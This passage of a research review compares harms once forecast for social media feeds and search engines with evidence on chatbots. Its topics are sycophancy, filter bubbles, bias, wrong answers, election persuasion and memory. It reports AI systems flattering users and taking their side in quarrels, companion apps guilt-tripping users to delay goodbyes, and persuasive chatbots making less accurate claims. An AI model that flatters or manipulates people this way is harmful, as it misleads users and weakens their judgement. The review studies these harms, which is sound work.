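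In that first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the metrics were good. OpenAI called its analysis of the causes an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from that signal.

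### What flattery does to people

Restoring the old version did not get rid of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from seven developers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

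The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Participants then rated their views on a scale from 1 to 7.

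| Effect of the sycophantic AI compared with the other one | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues accounted for personality, age and attitudes to AI, which suggests that the risk is not limited to vulnerable people. They also found that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or discuss how that person might see things.

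The second experiment is more realistic, and its effects are much smaller. The 10% fall was about half a point on the seven-point scale. Participants reported their intentions immediately after the conversation, so the experiment does not show whether fewer of them apologised. No one could check who had been in the right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. Still, the experiment shows the same split that makes feeds harmful, because people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to mend a relationship.

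Many users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin and colleagues quote one who wanted to scream at ChatGPT's constant praise and others who wrote instructions to stop it. But some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma looked for affirmation and found it helpful, so the researchers argue against removing sycophancy entirely. Their evidence again comes from Reddit posts about sycophancy, so it leaves out people who had never noticed the flattery.

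People's first reactions are also a poor guide to what they will think a few weeks later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions whose tone ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

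In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people grew sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to how people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people valued its warmth.

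### How chatbots differ from feeds

A defender of chatbots could say that their makers earn money from subscriptions and so don't need to keep people talking. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether she asks two questions a day or two hundred, and longer conversations cost more to run. When OpenAI announced its ads, it called subscriptions its long-term priority and kept ads out of its more expensive plans, according to Fortune.

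This difference is real but shrinking. DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 4%, paid for the Plus or Pro plans in October 2025. EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected ads to provide 36% of its revenue by 2030 and many Plus subscribers to move to ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan with ads. For now, ChatGPT's ad revenue is small compared with that of social media. Even $3 billion a year would be about 1.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

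Advertising may also give chatbot companies more reason to attract questions about purchases than to prolong visits. A person who asks which washing machine to buy is valuable to advertisers even if the conversation takes two minutes, while someone who chats all evening about a bad day may be worth little to them. In this respect, chatbot advertising is closer to search advertising than to advertising in a social media feed.

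Chatbots also lack an endless supply of posts, and many tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet or translating a letter, come to a natural end. But a chatbot can encourage someone to continue. ChatGPT often ended its answers by offering to do more, and some users studied by Noshin and colleagues thought this was meant to increase engagement.

Companion apps are more like feeds because a friendship has no task to finish. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 1,200 real goodbyes on popular companion apps. The companion answered more than a third of them with a tactic for delaying the user, such as guilt-tripping them or hinting at something they would miss. When the researchers tested such replies on 3,300 American adults, the most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as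 a neutral farewell did.

People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, just as an infuriating post can hold someone's attention in a feed. The tactics were also a risk for the companies, because people who felt manipulated were more inclined to stop using the app. One mental wellness app did not use them, so a companion can work without them. It is unclear from the study whether developers wrote these replies deliberately, trained the companions to prolong conversations, or failed to notice that the companions had picked up the habit from human writing.

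ChatGPT's flattery probably came from training on approval. Developers had for years trained models on people's judgements of which answer was better, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a signal based on the approval of ordinary users. Advertising was not the cause. The update appeared almost ten months before the first ads, so a ban on advertising in chatbots would not have prevented it. Cheng and colleagues also found sycophancy in models from several developers, including Anthropic, which later campaigned against ads in chatbots.

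Attention still mattered. The trial that helped persuade OpenAI to release the update measured patterns of use, among other things. Even before it sold any ads, OpenAI had a commercial reason to please its users, because people who like a chatbot are more likely to return and to subscribe. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that developers have little incentive to reduce a behaviour that brings people back.

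Sycophancy therefore arose by a different route from the one Schneier and Sanders described. It fits the older comparison by Weidinger and colleagues somewhat better, because they tied the danger to any product whose developer optimised its output for the metrics that recommenders use, and a thumbs-up is one of those metrics, similar to a "like" on a post. But they expected people to spend their time badly, and it is too early to judge whether chatbots cause this on a large scale. The four-week trial of ChatGPT, in which people averaged about five minutes a day, gives little sign of it, but it ended before ads gave OpenAI a new reason to want longer or more frequent visits.

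## From filter bubbles in feeds to echo chambers in chatbots

A chatbot that takes its user's side in a quarrel might also do so in politics. Researchers who fear this often warn of "echo chambers", where people hear little except their own opinions. The warning comes from an older forecast about websites, search engines and social media. Researchers have since tested that forecast in several large studies.

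### Two forecasts about personalised media

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out an early version of the filter bubble argument in his 2001 book *Republic.com*. He feared that the internet would make it easy for readers to put together a "Daily Me", a newspaper with only the subjects and opinions they liked. They would stop coming across views they had not chosen and would talk mainly to people who agreed with them. Groups of like-minded people tend to end up with more extreme opinions than their members started with.

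In Sunstein's account, people do most of the filtering themselves. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser put more of the blame on software. Google had begun personalising search results for all its users in 2009. Pariser also noticed that his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed. He clicked more often on links from liberal friends, so Facebook showed him more of those, which left him fewer conservative links to click on. He had not chosen this filter and could not see what it removed.

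If Pariser was right, Democrats and Republicans should see different search results and feeds, while if Sunstein was right, they should choose different items even from the same list. Both forecasts also depend on the claim that seeing mostly one side makes people's opinions more extreme. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar complains that such early predictions treated possible effects of technology as inevitable.

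### What Google showed people and what they chose

The best test of search engines separates Pariser's mechanism from Sunstein's. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues recruited volunteers around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. A browser extension saved the Google results shown to 276 people in the first round and 459 in the second. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which sites they visited overall. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2023.

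Each news site has a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed people was roughly the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Most of it disappeared when Robertson and colleagues controlled for people's age, other characteristics and search terms. People chose more partisan news than Google showed them, which fits Sunstein's account much better than Pariser's. However, the scores apply to whole sites, so they would miss differences between articles in the same newspaper. Google may also have personalised its results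 more heavily when Pariser was writing.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Facebook looked more like an echo chamber. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) examined what American adults saw there in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. But explicitly political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, and much of the rest wasn't news either.

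Many of the political news links that did appear on Facebook and Instagram reached mainly conservatives or mainly liberals, according to UT Austin's summary of the wider project, *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023).

To find out whether this affected people's opinions, Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 participants, reducing the like-minded content in some users' feeds for three months around the election. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and how much they disliked the other party. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects as small as 0.12 standard deviations. People in the treated group were more likely to react to the like-minded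 posts they still saw.

In a companion experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' personalised feeds with chronological ones (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). On Facebook, these users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the algorithm had caused some of the narrowing that Pariser described. They also spent much less time on the platforms, but their political views did not become significantly less polarised.

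Both experiments used Facebook's standard feed as the comparison, and that feed was unusual at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. They were criticizing Guess and colleagues' conclusions about misinformation, but Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment over the same dates. If Meta had temporarily made the normal feed less harmful, a comparison with it could understate the harm the feed usually does.

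Removing a possible cause also does not necessarily undo its effects. Some participants had used Facebook for more than a decade, and three months of a more mixed feed might not change opinions they had formed over those years. Nyhan and colleagues note that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it, but for ethical reasons they chose not to test this.

### Slanted videos

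*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a site built to look like YouTube and filled with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

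The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos about 12 percentage points less often. Across three experiments, the few detectable effects on opinion were shifts of 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the fear that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole" by showing them steadily more extreme videos. People who watched such a sequence ended up with much the same opinions as people whose videos stayed equally extreme throughout. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

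The result is informative even though the average session lasted only 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues reviewed comparable experiments in one leading journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments changed people's opinions. Their own method could also detect a change, since moderates who started with a conservative video sometimes ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

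A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues tested slanted recommendations that were not based on each participant's viewing history, although personal profiles were central to Pariser's argument. They also accept that years of use could have a larger effect, that their study could have missed a small group of vulnerable people, and that YouTube may have been worse before it changed its algorithm in 2019.

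### Evidence that feeds do change opinions

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, give the worry more support. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week before the 2024 election. They targeted posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence.

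People who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more of them cooled by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are uncertain, and the warming could have been as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that new ranking systems, most of them designed to reduce polarisation, significantly affected it in a field experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit.

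The X experiment suggests that hostile posts make people dislike their political opponents, whereas Pariser predicted that the trouble would come from seeing too little of the other side. The distinction affects the remedy, because a feed with more posts from opponents could also contain more hostility. Earlier experiments that gave people more content from the other party had mixed results, and at least one increased polarisation.

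In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm as X had designed it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several issues. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch.

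Turning the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after returning to a chronological feed. This may help explain why the Facebook experiments found so little. If a feed changes people's opinions mainly when they first use it, taking it away later will show no effect, however large its initial effect was. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

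The experiment is good evidence that a feed can influence politics, but it doesn't show a filter bubble. A filter bubble should have given Democrats fewer conservative posts, but the algorithm gave them more (9.3% of the political posts they saw, compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed). It also moved opinion in one direction instead of driving the two sides further apart, and it had no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party.

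All these experiments also changed the feeds of only a few people, so they could not show how politicians and video makers adapt when they learn what an algorithm rewards. If feeds have made politics more extreme by changing what people publish, people with chronological feeds would be affected too, and comparing them with other users would not reveal the effect.

The evidence supports part of the original forecast. Many people see mostly their own side on social media, partly because of algorithms but largely because of whom they follow and what they choose to view. Evidence that this makes their opinions more extreme is weak, though the long-term effects are unknown.

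### The forecast moves to chatbots

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind applied the idea to language models in 2021, before most of these results were available. In their discussion of disinformation, they warned that language models could worsen "existing feedback loops in news consumption", such as filter bubbles and echo chambers. They expected a loss of shared knowledge and more polarisation, especially if companies used language models in products that resembled recommender systems.

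The report also describes a more direct route, in which a chatbot's false answer makes someone more confident in an opinion they already held. This doesn't require a feed or any selection of news.

Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao tested the idea in a laboratory study, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024). According to *ConSearcher* (2026), participants wrote essays on controversial questions, such as whether the federal government should fund cities that limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Searching with a chatbot made people more likely to look for information that agreed with them, and their opinions became more polarised. A chatbot biased towards the user's own view could make this worse. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), this line of research found that even a chatbot designed to be neutral can have these effects because of how people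 interact with it.

That would make the chatbot's echo chamber closer to Sunstein's idea than to Pariser's, because a person who asks "Why is this policy a failure?" has chosen a side before the software responds.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (October 2026) found similar narrowing on a non-political subject. In its experiment, people searched for live events by chatting with an AI system, using ordinary filters, or combining the two. Those who only chatted searched an average of 1.10 of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.87 for those who used filters. With an empty chat box, people ask for what they already have in mind, without a list of filters to remind them of other options. But searching only for concerts does not make people more extreme, so calling this an "echo chamber" stretches the term far beyond what Sunstein feared.

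Evidence on political opinions is more mixed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue after reading balanced information. The conversations changed people's opinions. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but there was no evidence that the models did. This does not show that the models drove the parties apart.

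A chatbot can also challenge people's opinions instead of reinforcing them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that argued against them than to either of two other kinds. This only works if someone sets the chatbot up to disagree and people are willing to use it.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that using chatbots to help write posts could push people's stated positions further apart by affirming what they already think, while making people less hostile to opponents. Its title presents both effects as findings. But what people post with a chatbot's help may not be what they believe, and many other things have influenced political debate since ChatGPT appeared.

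The projected harm therefore cannot yet be judged. Chatbots can narrow what people look for, but nobody has shown that ordinary use over months or years makes people's political opinions more extreme.

### A projection is only as good as its source

The filter bubble analogy is weaker than the ELIZA one in one respect, because the harm was uncertain even in the earlier technology. In Bartha's terms, the prior association was in doubt. People had confided in ELIZA, so the open question there was whether they would do the same with later chatbots.

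Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that personalised feeds made people's opinions more extreme, and that if feeds did, there is an 80% chance that chatbots will too. The probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so arguing from feeds to chatbots can never make the harm from chatbots more likely than the harm from feeds. Chatbots could also polarise people for reasons that don't apply to feeds, which would raise the total probability, but that requires separate evidence.

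Writers can easily miss the weakness because the claim about feeds is familiar. Liu and colleagues observe that a growing number of studies take the harm from algorithms for granted and move on to related questions. Weidinger and colleagues likewise described the feedback loops as already existing. Once enough people repeat a claim this way, a new technology can seem to confirm a pattern that nobody has established.

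### Why chatbots may fit the forecast better than feeds did

Pariser may still have described the right mechanism too early. Most posts in a feed are not about politics, and a feed's software can't rewrite them to suit the reader. A chatbot can adjust which facts it includes, their order and its tone, and if it has a memory, it can base these choices on months of earlier conversations. The user typically sees one answer instead of a page of competing links.

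Chatbots already respond to some of these cues. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* cites research in which language models described public figures more or less favourably depending on the user's stated political affiliation. The tendency to agree with users, which Cheng and colleagues measured in personal quarrels, would also bring answers closer to the user's views. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) argues that the resulting echo chambers would be harder to detect than those on social media, because each would exist only within one person's conversations.

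This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it supports only half of the forecast, that people will hear their own opinions repeated. It leaves open whether repetition makes those opinions more extreme. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that a more mixed feed affected people differently if they had previously seen the most like-minded content. A chatbot that argues in fluent, personal prose may be more persuasive than a friend's post, or people may discount its agreement once they notice that it agrees with everything.

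Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people a chatbot with memory and others the same chatbot without it, then tracking their reading and opinions for a year or more. The experiment on X suggests recruiting people who have never used the memory feature, because switching it off for existing users might not undo its earlier effects.

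## From search results to AI answers

Critics of search engines worried about personalisation, and also accused them of repeating stereotypes, presenting wrong answers as fact, swaying voters and weakening people's memories. Chatbots now answer many of the questions that people used to type into a search box, and since 2024 Google has put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of its results.

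A traditional search engine ranks pages that other people have written and leaves the reader to choose between them, whereas an AI system writes one answer, sometimes with links. This change began before chatbots. Google started showing a single highlighted answer above its results in 2014, according to *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which cites figures suggesting that 43.9% of searches ended without a click in 2016 and 64.8% in 2020.

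| Harm attributed to search engines | Cause that AI answers might share | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes about social groups | Web text that contains the stereotypes | Occurred on a smaller scale |
| Wrong answers presented as fact | Software that repeats claims from the web without reliably checking them | Occurred as projected |
| Influence on voters | People's trust in whatever the software puts first | Cannot yet be judged |
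| Weaker memory and learning | People's expectation that they can look things up again | Occurred by another route |

### Stereotypes about social groups

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a search for her name produced an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The background-check company behind the ad had no arrest record under that name.

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested how common this was by searching for 2,184 full names on Google and on the Reuters news site, which also carried Google's ads. Some had first names given mostly to black babies, such as DeShawn, and the rest had first names given mostly to white babies, such as Jill. On Reuters, 60% of the company's ads for black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% for white-identifying names. On Google, 92% of the company's ads for black-identifying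 names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for white-identifying names.

The company said it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. Google's software may have favoured the version people clicked on most, but Sweeney could not see how it selected a version. Either way, the wording came from an advertiser, not from web pages.

Safiya Noble examined Google's search results in her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*. Some years earlier, she had searched for "black girls" and found that pornography dominated the first page. She blamed racism and sexism in society, but also Google's commercial priorities. Google later changed the results for that phrase.

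Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, so there was good reason to expect them to pick up the same stereotypes. Amit Haim, Alejandro Salinas and Julian Nyarko tested this with names, much as Sweeney had, in *What's in a Name?* (2024). They asked models for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer that person for a used bicycle. The advice tended to disadvantage people whose names suggested they were black or female, and black women fared worst. Adding a relevant number to the question could remove the difference.

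Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models also respond to dialect. When a text was in African American English, the models matched its author with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to recommend a conviction in an imaginary trial. Training the models to make more positive statements about black people had not removed this hidden bias.

Other tests found less bias, or bias in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a user's name sometimes changed ChatGPT's answer, but that fewer than 1% of those differences reflected a harmful stereotype. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several models realistic hiring tasks and found that the models tended to favour black candidates over white ones and women over men. That is still discrimination, but not the kind people would have predicted from Noble's search results.

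"Occurred on a smaller scale" is the best grade because openly degrading answers are now much rarer than the results Noble described. The remaining bias is also harder to notice. Anyone who searched for "black girls" could see the problem on the screen, but someone who asks a chatbot what to offer for a bicycle sees only one price. Finding the pattern requires repeating the question with many different names.

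### Wrong answers presented as fact

Google's highlighted answers were sometimes badly wrong. In 2017 a search for "presidents in the klan" produced a box naming four US presidents, although no president is known to have belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. Voice assistants, which also give one answer at a time, often made mistakes. Epstein and colleagues cite error rates from about 13% for Google's assistant to 48% for Microsoft's.

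AI systems were already making similar mistakes in 2021, when Weidinger and colleagues listed false medical advice among the harms that researchers had observed. It was less clear how often they would do so in everyday use. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest tests. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news.

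The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it, was the most common problem and affected 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. A correct answer that cited the wrong source could count toward the 45%, so that figure is not the share of answers that were false. On questions that drew on BBC journalism, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%, according to ASIS International.

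In a harder test, Columbia University's Tow Center asked eight AI search tools to identify and cite news articles. Fortune (2025) reports that the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time and rarely indicated uncertainty.

For simple factual questions, AI answers are much more accurate. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes a test in which the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from a standard benchmark. The AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model.

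The answers became harder to check over the same period. In October, 37% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, and by February 56% did. Together, the two measures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%.

Google objected that the benchmark contained mistakes and did not resemble real searches. Oumi also used AI to mark the answers, and it may have marked some wrongly. The estimate in the Star's article of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour assumes that every Google search produces an AI Overview and is as difficult as a test question. More importantly, as The Decoder points out, Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. Web pages are often wrong too, so the added risk from AI Overviews is unknown.

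The harm occurred as projected, since AI answers contain confidently worded falsehoods often enough to matter. Readers are also less likely to notice an error when they get a single answer. When a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, just above a newspaper headline about it. He noticed the contradiction because the page still included the old list of links, which a chatbot might not have shown him.

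### Whether web text explains both

*Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a review of the risks to chatbot users, traces both bias and false answers partly to the internet text used to train models. Some recent errors fit this explanation well. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming to have won an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's AI answer ranked him first among tech journalists who competed in such events. An older answer box could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

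Other errors came from the AI rather than the web. Google's AI was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Its answer linked to the organisation's site, which listed him as a member, but stated that there was no record of his joining. A search engine that only copied text could not have contradicted its source. Many of the sourcing errors in the EBU's test are similar, because the model had to write an answer and attach a source to it, and it could get either one wrong.

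Web text can also correct a model's mistakes. In Google's test, the model behind AI Overviews gave incorrect information 28% of the time when used on its own. Google says AI Overviews are more accurate because they retrieve information from its search engine before answering.

Shared material is therefore a good but incomplete explanation of why both harms carried over. It made the forecast safer than the one about recommender systems, because developers who wanted a fluent, general-purpose model had little alternative to training it on the web. But it gave little basis for predicting what they would do to the model afterwards. Further training suppressed the crudest stereotypes and may have reversed some others, while writing new answers introduced errors that would remain even if developers removed every false or prejudiced page from the training text.

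### Search rankings and undecided voters

In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether a search engine could change people's votes. They built an imitation of Google called Kadoodle and filled it with 30 real search results about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, two candidates in Australia's 2010 election. They recruited Americans, who knew almost nothing about either candidate. *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein's testimony to the US Senate, reprints their paper (Epstein, 2023).

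Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said how they would vote, searched for up to 15 minutes and then said again how they would vote. Epstein and Robertson gave every group the same pages and changed only their order, so that the top results favoured Gillard for one group, Abbott for another and neither for a control group.

They measured the effect as the growth in support for whichever candidate the rankings favoured:

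vote manipulation power = (supporters afterwards − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

In the first experiment, each biased group had 34 people. Before searching, 8 people in the Gillard group supported Gillard and 23 in the Abbott group supported Abbott, a total of 31. After searching, those numbers were 22 and 24, a total of 46, which is an increase of 48.4%.

Two more small experiments produced figures of 63.3% and 36.7%, and a national one with 2,100 people produced 37.1%. Epstein and Robertson then tested 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election campaign. These voters knew the candidates well, and the figure fell to 10.6%. Only 0.5% of them showed any sign of noticing the bias.

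In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that these percentages are misleading because the measure adds together shifts towards rival candidates, although anyone rigging a search engine would favour only one. The measure is also easy to mistake for the share of people who change their minds. In the first experiment, the net change was 15 votes among 68 people, or 22%, and all but one of those votes went to Gillard. In India, the favoured candidates gained between 2% and 4% of the participants in their groups.

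Epstein and Robertson also used the measure to estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn:

margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × vote manipulation power

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the power is 25%, the margin is 2%. Zweig rejects this formula too, but it is reasonable for two candidates who start level. If a candidate's share of undecided voters rises by a quarter, from 50% to 62.5%, that candidate leads by 25 points among them. The formula's main weakness is the figure used for the power, because the Australian experiments probably exaggerate the effect in an election where people know the candidates.

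The rankings were also far more slanted than real ones. The Daily Beast noted that participants had to reach the fourth or fifth page to find anything that strongly favoured the other candidate. Epstein and Robertson accepted that the effect might soon fade, but expected repeated exposure to strengthen it. Google's chief executive told Congress that the company had looked into Epstein's findings and considered his methods flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019).

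The experiments are good evidence that the order of search results can influence people who know little about a choice. They do not show that Google has ever changed an election, and in later work Robertson found that Google showed Democrats and Republicans much the same news.

Epstein and colleagues then tested single answers. In one experiment, they showed some people biased search results and others the same results with an equally biased answer box on top. The two groups moved towards the favoured candidate by 44.1% and 48.7% respectively on the same measure, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in another experiment, people who asked an imitation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, a single question shifted by more than 40%. One answer could apparently influence people about as much as a page of slanted results, at least when they knew nothing about the candidates.

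### Chatbots that argue a case

A chatbot can go further than an answer box by responding to a voter's objections. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of political persuasion by chatbots. In the *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations had larger effects than typical video advertisements. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Some shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

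In their *Science* paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

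Tailoring arguments to the individual, which people had feared from online advertising, added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The follow-up study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the quantity of information is what matters. It compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000, but the AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write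 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This differs from the cause in the Kadoodle experiments, where the influence came from an order of search results that hardly anyone noticed. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the results apply to real campaigns. Voters might end such a conversation quickly, or never start it. But people who ask an ordinary chatbot about politics do not expect it to take sides and may be less guarded.

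In all these studies, researchers told the models what to argue. The harm Epstein fears would occur only if a company or campaign did the same on a scale large enough to affect an election result. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but nobody has shown that this has changed an election, so the harm cannot yet be judged.

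Kadoodle's users could always scroll down to the other candidate's pages. Replacing the list with a single answer removes that protection, because a chatbot instructed to persuade can leave out the opposing case entirely. A user can still ask for that case or consult another chatbot.

### Memory and learning

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published *Google Effects on Memory* in *Science*. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements remembered fewer of them afterwards than those who believed it would erase them. In another, people answered difficult questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. They were slower with computer-related words such as "Google", which suggested that the hard questions had made them think of looking up the answers.

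In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and the experiment with coloured words was one of the eight that failed to replicate. They did not repeat the experiment with saved statements. In 2021 Benjamin Storm and a colleague found that people remembered saved information less well, but only if they thought the saving was reliable. The Google effect may therefore be real but narrow, and none of these experiments shows that search engines have weakened people's memory in general.

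Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared search with AI answers in experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in total. People learned about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either web links or an AI summary, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who read the summary wrote shorter and less original advice, even when the summary and the links contained the same facts. Melumad and Yun argue that people who use links learn more because they have to find, compare and combine the information themselves.

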